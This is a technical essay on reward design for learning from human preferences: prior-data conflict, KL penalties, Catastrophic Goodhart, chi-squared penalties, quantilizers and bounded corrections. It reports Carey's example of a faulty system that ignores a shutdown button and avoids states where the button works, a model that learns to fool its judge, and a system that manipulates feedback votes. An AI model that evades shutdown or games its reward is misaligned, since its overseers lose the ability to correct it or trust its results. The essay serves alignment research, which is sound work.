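In *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) define prior–data conflict as the true value lying in the tails of the prior. They show that the conclusions they study may depend heavily on the exact prior when there is such a conflict, but depend little on it otherwise.

Nobody can observe the true value, so a designer has to test whether the data would be surprising under the prior. With τ = 0.5, A should get 6 or fewer of 20 votes about once in 180 tries. Such a low count is a clear warning, but it shows only that r0 and the votes disagree.

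Labellers can share an error, so a raw correction of −1.85 could come from an error in r0, an error shared by the labellers, or both. Collecting more votes from the same labellers makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't separate the two errors.

Heavy-tailed priors resolve the conflict in favour of the data because the designer has already decided to trust the data. Gagnon states this assumption and calls it strong. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, describe the general method as choosing heavy tails so that conflicts are resolved in favour of the more credible source. If the designer gives heavy tails to the labellers' shared error instead of to Δ, the estimate will stay near r0 and the votes will lose their influence. The mathematical guarantees also cover only fairly simple cases, and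 O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, warn that the existing results don't extend to models as complex as those in routine use.

Using normal distributions on both sides avoids choosing one source over the other, but it can produce a compromise that neither supports. In the example, the estimate of 0 means people are evenly split, while r0 predicts 73% for A and the votes show 30%.

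Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, suggest that the system become less certain instead. In one example, Alice tells an assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The options range from a nine-hour flight for $1 to a one-hour flight for $9. They want the assistant to keep the whole range of trade-offs between time and money open, and to ask Alice before booking. More generally, they want a system to start on a plan but pause before any action that would make one of the plausible objectives impossible to satisfy.

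This approach takes time and human attention, and a system that considers too many objectives can't do much. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reduce the problem by having the system act confidently where both sources recommend the same behaviour. They acknowledge that this fails if both sources recommend the same bad behaviour, which leaves no conflict to detect.

### Possibilities with probability zero

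Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability, so an objective that starts at zero probability stays at zero whatever the data are. For example, a bound on the correction gives zero prior probability to every objective outside the permitted range.

Votes can raise a tiny probability, but they can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose the designer considers only two possible gaps, r0's gap of 1 and the voters' gap of −0.85, and gives the second a probability of one in a million. If 30% of people choose A, about 34 votes are enough to make the two equally probable. With a starting probability of one in a trillion, it takes about 69 votes.

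Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how this can affect a system that infers values from human commands. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a system is uncertain about what a person wants and treats the person's commands as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and others had argued that such a system has a reason to obey a shutdown command, since the command suggests that continuing would be harmful. Carey objects that the argument depends on the true reward being among those the system considers.

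In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. The unknown number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the system use 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty system rates the risky action at 2 or 54, both higher than the safe action's 1. Even if it learns θ perfectly from the person's commands, it still takes the risky action.

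In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the person loses 50. That contributes −2.5 to the expected value, which no strategy can offset because the highest payoff in the game is 2. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it.

A system can also fail because it lacks a distinction that matters. Carey describes a person who always chooses a good action over a bad one, and a system that treats the two as the same. The system predicts the person's choices perfectly, so it passes a check for errors in its model. It then repeatedly performs the bad action. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a similar concern about systems that modify themselves. If a system discards the features it needs to represent a concept such as consent, it will treat people's corrections about consent as noise.

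Even when the true objective has a positive probability, the evidence may not be enough to identify it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a person whose best action under their true goal is also a best action under another goal. Seeing that action can't make the system certain of the true goal, however rational the person is. For example, suppose the two goals start out equally likely, and the true goal has one best action while the other has two. Seeing the shared action raises the probability of the true goal only to two thirds.

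An anchor can worsen this problem by influencing which behaviour people compare. A KL penalty, for instance, excludes any output that the reference policy gives zero probability.

### Constraints that should withstand evidence

Lock-in can be useful, because some constraints are meant to hold regardless of what the system learns. In Carey's remedy, for example, the programmers hard-code the system to obey shutdown commands, so the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

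Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the system having the right prior, reward formula and categories of action. A small, simple module that programmers can verify is easier to get right than all three. The system must also have no incentive to disable the module. In a version of the example where the faulty system can avoid the states in which the button works, it does, and the expected value becomes negative again. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down also fails, because it then shuts down even when it is working properly.

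A permanent constraint makes most sense when someone could manipulate the feedback and a mistake could cause irreversible harm. Suppose r0 forbids an action, and the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the ban is wrong. Honest labellers would oppose the ban only if it were wrong. But there is also a 1% chance that somebody, perhaps the system itself, can make the votes come out against the ban regardless. After unlimited votes against it, the probability that the ban is wrong is

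0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

The odds that the ban is wrong never exceed about 11 to 1. If lifting a correct ban would do more than 11 times as much harm as lifting a mistaken one would do good, the designer should keep the ban whatever the votes are. In that case a permanent ban works as well as careful reasoning about the evidence, and it is much simpler to implement.

Both conditions matter. If nobody could manipulate the feedback, enough votes would justify lifting even a ban on something very dangerous. If the harm were small or reversible, the designer could lift the ban on a trial basis and learn from the result.

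The constraint itself may be wrong, so even a faulty ban should leave the system with an acceptable alternative, such as shutting down in Carey's example. People should also be able to change the constraint through a process that the system can't influence, such as a review by engineers. The designer can then correct the constraint even though the system's learning can't change it.

Most parts of a written objective don't meet these conditions. Maximising mean speed is a poor candidate for permanent protection, because the harm builds up, people can report it, and a controller that cannot learn from those reports will keep blocking the on-ramp. A rule against driving on the pavement is a better candidate, because breaking it can kill someone, and obeying it when an exception would have been justified usually causes only a short delay.

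## What does a KL penalty hold in place?

A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference policy already does, so it protects the written objective r0 only if that policy follows r0. The penalty doesn't weaken as people supply more comparisons. It also adds so little for rare outputs that a policy can sometimes exploit extreme reward errors with almost no penalty. In experiments, it helped most where the reward was easy to exploit and sometimes did harm where the reward was accurate.

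### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence. For a single prompt, this is the sum over outputs y of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/πref(y))]. Its derivative with respect to π(y) is r(y) − β log(π(y)/πref(y)) − β. At the optimum, this must be the same for every output, because otherwise the policy could do better by moving some probability from one output to another. Solving for π gives

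π*(y) = πref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out this derivation and notes that no other policy does as well, because the objective is strictly concave. Z cancels when we compare two outputs, so the odds of B over A are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β).

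Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and B's learned reward is 1 higher than A's. The best policy gives B a probability of 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a designer can learn little from a value of β that works in another system whose rewards have a different scale.

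### When the reference policy follows r0

A designer can build the written objective into the reference policy by first training on r0 alone, with a penalty coefficient β0. If the starting model has no preferences of its own, the resulting reference policy is proportional to exp(r0/β0). The designer then trains on the learned correction δ with coefficient β. Multiplying the factors gives

π* ∝ exp(r0/β0 + δ/β) = exp((r0 + (β0/β) × δ) / β0)

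So the penalty amounts to adding the correction to r0 with weight β0/β, which corresponds to a shrinkage factor of 1 − β0/β. The table shows this for the running example, where β0 is 1, r0 favours A by 1, and the votes imply a correction of −1.85.

| β | Weight on the correction | Shrinkage factor | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 52% |
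| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 63% |
| Very large | 0 | 1 | 73% |

The penalty shrinks the correction when β is larger than β0 and enlarges it when β is smaller. Setting β equal to β0 applies the correction exactly as estimated, which suits a designer who has already shrunk δ by the right amount.

If the designer trains on r0 + δ instead of δ in the second stage, r0 is counted twice, once in the reference policy and once in the reward. With β and β0 both 1, the gap becomes 2 − 1.85 = 0.15, and the system chooses A 54% of the time instead of 30%.

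In practice, the starting model already favours some answers over others. Its probabilities multiply the result at both stages, so these preferences survive alongside r0. If the reference policy was never trained on r0, only these preferences remain, and they may conflict with the written objective. Suppose in the earlier case that r0 favours B by 1, people agree, and the reference policy gives B a probability of 0.1 because such answers were rare in its training text. At β = 1, the system still chooses A 77% of the time. Raising β to be cautious would move it further from both the written objective and people's preferences.

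A designer can also use several reference policies, one of which follows the written rules. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum for a weighted sum of KL penalties. In the formula, a weighted geometric average of the reference policies, which averages the logarithms of their probabilities, replaces the single reference policy. Suppose a policy trained on r0 gives A 73%, a general-purpose model gives A 10%, and both have equal weight. The combined reference policy then gives A about 35%. The designer can adjust the weights to control how much r0 influences the combined policy, but that policy excludes any output that either of the two never produces.

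### A prior that more data cannot outweigh

The formula for the best policy, π*, looks like Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. They show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the trained policy to this posterior. Fan extends this interpretation to several other training methods and calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood.

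This reading explains why the penalty is useful even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A user who asks for a poem ten times probably doesn't want the same one each time, and the penalty keeps some of the reference policy's variety.

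But the analogy fails when the amount of data changes. Additional votes gradually outweigh a real prior. Here the evidence is r/β, and although more votes make r more accurate, they don't make r/β any larger once r has settled on the right value.

Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.9, and 70% of people prefer B. With unlimited votes, the learned gap settles at 0.85 in favour of B, but at β = 1 the system still chooses A 79% of the time. B becomes the more likely answer only if the designer sets β below about 0.39. Like the constant shrinkage factor in the previous section, the penalty therefore leaves a bias that more votes cannot remove.

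Reducing β in proportion to the number of votes would make the reference policy lose influence as a real prior does, but the policy would collapse onto the highest-scoring output as β approached zero. Maintaining variety requires a fixed β, so β can't also express a doubt about the reward that fades with evidence. It makes more sense to anchor δ, whose penalty δ²/(2τ²) already weakens relative to the data, and to choose β for variety. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their reading offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

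The penalty also excludes outputs that the reference policy never produces, but language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty usually makes unlikely outputs harder to reach, not impossible. An output with reference probability p needs a reward about β × log(1/p) above the typical one to become as likely as all other outputs combined. If p is one in a trillion and β is 0.1, the reward must be about 2.8 higher. Even then, training may never find the output, because it learns from samples of the policy's current outputs.

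### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

The KL divergence weights each output by how often the trained policy produces it. A policy can therefore limit the penalty by exploiting a reward error only rarely, which is worthwhile if the error is large enough.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the reference policy is as close to zero as you like. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

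The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of all outputs with a reward above a high threshold t to c/t. Each of these outputs earns at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average reward. For c = 10, the table compares a heavy-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light-tailed reward, which exceeds t with probability exp(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
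|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, this strategy requires a divergence of about 10 at every threshold, and any policy that gains 10 units of reward requires at least about 7.6. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero as the policy shifts to rarer and more extreme outputs, so the reward gain can outweigh the penalty at any value of β. The formula for π* also fails, because Z is infinite for every β. Fan's derivation avoids this by assuming that rewards have an upper limit.

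Such a policy's divergence from the reference policy is close to zero, and Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can then hardly change. So if the extreme rewards are errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward stays near the reference policy's level while the measured reward grows without limit. But if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

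These results show that harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's rewards for text written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that this reward model overrates. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from the chat model but would gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

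Light tails don't guarantee safety if the size of the errors depends on an output's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs whose quality is within 1 of the average have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have none. The measured reward is right on average at every level of quality. But about one output in 800 scores above 6 because of an error, while only one in a billion has true quality that high. A system that accepts only outputs with very high scores would accept almost entirely mediocre ones.

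A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, and adding a bounded correction to a bounded r0 keeps the total reward bounded. But bounding the reward can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading system, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If the designer clips its rewards, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, so the system isn't trained to avoid the ruinous one more strongly.

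### Chi-squared penalties

The KL penalty is cheap for rare outputs because it charges for the logarithm of π/πref. The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ πref) = average of π(y)/πref(y) over outputs from π, minus 1

Suppose a policy raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 10,000, and its natural logarithm is 9.2. Multiplied by the new probability, the logarithm adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence, while the ratio adds about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 10 million while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

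With a penalty of β × χ², the best policy's ratio π/πref grows linearly with the reward, by 1/(2β) per unit, rather than exponentially. If an output has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 2 above all the others, then at β = 0.1 the KL optimum produces it 99.8% of the time, while the chi-squared optimum produces it about 11 times in a million. Under the chi-squared penalty, producing it half the time would require a reward gap of about 100,000. The policy is therefore barely able to exploit a rare error or to use a rare, excellent answer.

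Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the true reward and the reward in use, over the reference policy's behaviour. Measure each reward's improvement over the reference policy in units of its own standard deviation there. Then

true improvement ≥ (measured improvement − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

This follows from splitting the measured reward into ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. Changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − ρ²) times that maximum from the measured improvement and dividing by ρ gives the result.

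Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 1. A measured improvement of 0.9 then guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. If χ² were 4, the same measured improvement would not guarantee any true improvement. The guarantee covers errors of any kind, whether they come from r0 or from labellers. But the designer has to know the correlation with the true reward, which nobody can observe, and for some problems there may be no policy with a guaranteed improvement above zero.

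Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar recommendation by studying noise in learned rewards. They argue that optimisation goes wrong because algorithms use a fixed set of comparisons badly, not because the comparisons contain too little information. Their analysis relies on coverage, the average of π/πref over a policy's own outputs, which equals 1 + χ². If a policy always gives the same answer, its coverage is 10 when the reference policy gives that answer 10% of the time, and a million when the reference policy gives it once in a million times.

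An algorithm that ignores coverage may need enough comparisons to evaluate every policy it could choose, including the worst covered. Huang and colleagues prove that the number their method needs depends only on the coverage of the policy it is trying to match. The method changes one line of direct preference optimisation to combine chi-squared and KL penalties. It also guarantees that the resulting policy is never much worse than the reference policy.

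The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so an error that all labellers share would count as part of the true reward. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have this guarantee for general preferences, which may contain cycles.

The evidence from language models is favourable but limited. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. With no penalty, the true reward fell from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16. It reached 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty, a difference smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27). The researchers also picked the best coefficients using the true reward, which a designer couldn't do.

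For a model that gives a single answer, penalising changes in its individual choices is the same as penalising changes in its overall behaviour. In longer tasks, small changes in each choice can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in these tasks, almost every penalty on individual choices fails to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. They recommend penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each situation instead.

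### Clipping the penalty

Training software estimates the KL divergence by averaging log(π/πref) over sampled outputs. A few extreme values can make this estimate very noisy, so programmers often clip each value to between −τ and τ (τ here is the clipping threshold, not the width of the prior on r0). *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses clipping as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Lowering the threshold reduces the noise but changes the objective. Drawing more samples also reduces the noise, but it doesn't undo that change.

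Clipping also lets the policy move to outputs that the reference policy almost never produces, because it caps the penalty for any output at βτ. With β = 0.1 and τ = 5, the cap is 0.5. If an output's reward is more than 0.5 above the reference policy's average, a policy that always produces that output gets a higher penalized reward than the reference policy, no matter how rare the output was.

Tang and colleagues also bound how much worse a reward model can perform once the policy changes. The error in a policy's average reward is at most the reward model's typical error on its training data multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how much the new policy's outputs differ from that data. If the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and χ² is 99, the error could be as large as 0.5. This is a worst case, but it shows why a reward model's high accuracy on the original comparisons is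 weak evidence that it will be accurate for a policy that has moved far from them.

### Experiments on the strength of the penalty

The usual starting point is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models on imperfect reward models. According to Kwa and colleagues, its main finding is that the true reward starts to fall if the KL divergence grows too large. That suggests a moderately strong penalty. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the point that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

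In a more recent experiment, the weakest penalty tested worked best. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories. A small judge model compared pairs of new stories from the model in training, which learned from these comparisons by direct preference optimisation. In this method, β plays the same theoretical role as in the KL penalty. A larger "gold" judge, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, rated the results on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings.

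At the points in training with saved KL measurements, the highest gold rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002. The run at β = 0.1 later reached about 378. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between the two runs means the β = 0.002 run would win about 99% of comparisons. Ratings didn't always rise as β fell, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The best value was the smallest tested, so the optimum may be lower still.

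This is evidence against a strong default penalty, but it doesn't show that weak penalties are safe. The training runs were short, and a weak penalty may do harm only later. The gold judge supplied the small judge's training labels and belongs to the same model family, so the two may share errors. High ratings can also hide the loss of variety that Korbak and colleagues warn about. In one of the main runs, with β = 0.02, 94% of the outputs at the highest-rated point began with the same line.

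Instead of choosing one fixed strength, a designer can loosen the anchor during training. One method reduces β in stages. Another periodically resets the reference policy to the current policy. If each stage reaches its optimum, every reset multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k stages

π* ∝ πref × exp(k × r/β)

In theory, resetting the reference policy should give the same result as keeping the original one and reducing the KL coefficient from β to β/k.

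Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of the true reward. The declining β clearly beat a fixed one, but resets beat both. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against the dataset's own summaries.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed β | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
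| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The formula for the optimum can't explain this advantage. In one comparison, a run with five resets and a run without resets at a fifth of the β reached similar learned rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. They argue that resets steer training towards regions where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward, and that the reward model tends to be more accurate there.

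The advantage did not carry over to a second task, following general instructions. Resets won 27.1% of comparisons with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 49.2% with a 3-billion-parameter one, slightly less than the 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed KL penalty. A method that directly penalises steep changes in the reward did better than both, winning 29.2% and 59.2%.

Resets have a different weakness as a way of handling errors in r0, because they loosen the anchor as training proceeds, regardless of how much evidence has accumulated. Suppose the original reference policy follows r0 with β0 = 1, and the designer trains on δ with β = 4, resetting the reference after each stage. The correction has a weight of 0.25 after one stage and 1 after four. After eight stages its weight is 2, so the policy overcorrects even if nobody has supplied a new comparison.

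Ackermann and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, and the results show most clearly when a KL penalty helps. When a small language model judged the answers, training without the penalty reduced true accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, because the model learned to fool the judge. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. When a program checked the answers instead, the model reached 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. A smaller model trained with the same automatic check reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. The researchers hadn't tuned β for these problems, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

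Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the team behind Kimi K2 kept it for stability. Removing the penalty is reasonable when the reward is hard to exploit. A program that compares an answer with a known solution usually meets that condition, but a handwritten formula such as mean speed does not.

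## How does a bounded correction differ from a KL penalty?

A bounded correction limits how far learned preferences can move the reward of any single output from the hand-specified reward, r0, while a KL penalty limits how far the policy's behaviour can move on average from the reference policy. Either one alone can let a rare, harmful output become common, but together they cap how much more likely any output can become. In robot experiments, adding a bounded correction to a hand-specified reward made learning from few or faulty comparisons much more reliable. Most of that benefit probably came from the hand-specified reward, since the main baseline had a similar bound.

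### The bound and the scale of r0

The simplest way to bound a correction is to clip it, which leaves values between −c and c unchanged and replaces any others with the nearest limit. But once the raw value passes the limit, small changes to it have no effect, so training provides no signal for bringing it back. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, flattens gradually instead. It turns 0.1 into 0.10, 1 into 0.76 and 3 into 0.995, and it never reaches 1. Multiplying its output by c keeps the correction between −c and c.

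If the limit applies to each output's reward, the correction can reverse r0's ranking of two outputs only when their r0 rewards differ by less than 2c, so the right c depends on the scale of r0. In the traffic example, suppose that blocking the on-ramp gives a mean speed of 25 metres per second and letting cars merge gives 20. With c = 1, the strongest possible correction lowers the reward for blocking to 24 and raises the reward for merging to 21, so the controller keeps blocking the ramp however many people object. If the designer switched to kilometres per hour and left c at 1, the gap would be 18 and the correction would matter even less.

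The bound guarantees that a policy maximising the average of r0 + δ has an average r0 at most 2c below the best achievable. Otherwise, switching to the policy with the best average r0 would gain more than 2c in r0 and lose at most 2c in δ. This limits the damage that faulty labels can do, but also how much the correction can repair a faulty r0.

Unlike a KL penalty, a bounded correction doesn't limit changes in behaviour. If the hand-specified objective r0 scores two outputs almost equally, a tiny correction can switch the policy from always producing one to always producing the other.

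### A limit on each output's probability

Adding a KL penalty does limit them. Suppose the reference policy already follows r0, so the designer trains on δ alone with coefficient β. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, writes the KL optimum in a form that makes the limit easy to see:

π*(y) / πref(y) = exp((δ(y) − m) / β)

Here m is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(δ/β) under the reference policy. It is a kind of average of δ, so it lies between −c and c. The difference δ(y) − m therefore can't exceed 2c, and

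π*(y) ≤ exp(2c/β) × πref(y)

If the designer trains on r0 + δ instead, the same limit holds relative to the policy that r0 alone would produce at that β. The ratio to the original reference policy can be larger because r0 also moves the policy.

With c = 1 and β = 0.5, the correction can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(4), about 55, so an output that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 times stays below 0.6%. A limit on the KL divergence gives much weaker protection. With a limit of 0.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the policy can produce that same output 10% of the time if all of the allowed divergence goes toward it.

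The bound still allows large changes among ordinary outputs while keeping rare ones rare, so it isn't simply a stricter limit. With the same c and β, the policy can raise a fairly common answer from 5% to 74%, a divergence of about 1.7 nats.

The strength of the protection depends on c/β:

| c | β | Largest factor | Highest probability of a 1-in-10,000 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
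| 1 | 0.5 | 55 | 0.54% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 55 | 0.54% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 485 million | 99.998% |

A bound of 1 gives practically no protection at β = 0.1, so a designer who wants a weak KL penalty also needs a tight bound.

The correction also cannot reduce an output's probability below exp(−2c/β) times its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, the strongest correction at c = 1 and β = 0.5 reduces that only to 0.2%.

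Limiting each ratio also limits coverage, the average ratio in the analysis by Huang and colleagues. When the largest factor is 55, coverage can't exceed about 14. The combination therefore limits the chi-squared divergence without a separate penalty for it. These limits hold at the exact optimum, but a training run that misses it may exceed them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits each action's probability more directly. It ranks actions by the objective in use and picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, such as the actions people normally take. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution.

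If an unknown harm is never negative, its average can also rise by a factor of at most 1/q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a quantilizer that picks from the top 10%, whose expected harm is at most 10 times that of following the reference distribution. The factor of 55 in the earlier example corresponds to picking from the top 1.8%.

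A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so the designer doesn't need to bound the reward. A reward error of a million can only move an action to the top of the ranking. A quantilizer also earns more reward for the same limit on how much more likely an action can become. Suppose the reference policy's actions have rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1. At β = 0.5, the KL optimum makes the best actions about four times as likely and earns 0.54 on average. A quantilizer that picks from the top quarter has about the same limit and earns 0.75.

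*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when this protects the true objective. It splits the true reward into an explicit part, which the designer writes, and an implicit part, which corresponds to the specification error Δ. Suppose r0 is never lower than the true reward, and exceeds it by at most k on average over people's demonstrations. Then the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average r0 minus k/q. For example, if k is 0.02 and q is 0.1, its average true reward is at most 0.2 below its average r0.

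The guarantee disappears if r0 can also underrate actions without limit. For example, suppose r0 underrates half of people's actions by 100 and overrates the other half by 100. The average error is zero, but the top 10% may consist entirely of overrated actions. Carey proves that when errors have no limit in either direction, only imitating people has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading written rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the goal was to stay up and travel far. In all three, a system trained to maximise the written reward did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better. On the hopping task, picking from the top 1% also did much better than imitation, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

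One of those two was video pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey had 380 recorded games, so the top 10% contained only 38, which may have been too few to imitate well.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, predicts that limiting optimisation in this way would not be worth the loss in performance, because it restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly. The loss is large when valuable outputs are rare. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a limit of 55 keeps its success rate below 0.6% even when the reward is exactly right. The loss is much smaller when the reference policy already produces good outputs fairly often and the main danger comes from rare outputs.

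### Long tasks and repeated training

So far, each complete output has received one reward, but a robot usually receives a reward at every step, and the corrections add up. Over T steps, the total correction can reach cT in either direction. If the same actions always have the same results, a sequence of actions can become exp(2cT/β) times as likely. For a 500-step task with β = 0.5, keeping that factor at 55 requires a bound of 0.002 per step.

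Zhang notes that per-token probability ratios in language models accumulate in the same way over long responses. A ratio of 1.01 for every token multiplies to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens.

Quantilizers have the same weakness, and MIRI reports that they behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% ten times in a row, a particular sequence of choices can become 10 billion times as likely. The total expected harm still rises at most tenfold if each choice does its own harm and doesn't affect later situations, but there is almost no protection against harm that requires ten unusual choices in a row.

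*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to tasks with many steps by treating the unknown harm as a penalty at each step. Its algorithm shows that a quantilizing policy is not fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one. The designer still has to assume that harm takes the form of a per-step penalty.

Repeated training loosens the limit too. The method in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, one update can raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to at most 1.2 in 10,000. But if each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, 22 updates can raise it by a factor of 55. Resetting the reference policy between stages similarly loosens the limit on a bounded correction with a KL penalty. If one stage allows a factor of 55, two allow about 3,000.

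### Residual Reward Models

The most relevant experiments come from Cao and colleagues, who have revised their paper. They replaced a squared penalty with a tanh that limits the correction at each step to ±1.

In one task, Button-press, a simulated robot arm has to press a button whose position varies. The hand-written base reward is the negative sum of two distances, from the gripper to the object and from the object to its target. Every 5,000 training steps, a program compares 50 pairs of short clips using the benchmark's true reward, and the network learns the correction δ from these comparisons. The baselines learn the whole reward from comparisons.

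The researchers then made the answers less reliable. In one test, the program chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it erred mostly on close pairs. In the others, it answered wrongly on a fixed share of all pairs. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded.

| Reward | Errors mostly on close pairs | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
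| Distances plus correction | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Formula written by GPT-5 plus correction | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Reward learned from demonstrations plus correction | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

With 10% of labels wrong, the robot usually failed without the distance formula and almost always succeeded with it. With 15% wrong, the formula still helped a great deal, but the robot failed more than half the time. In separate tests on Button-press and a door-unlocking task, robots trained on a base alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, so the corrections may have done more harm than good with 15% of labels wrong.

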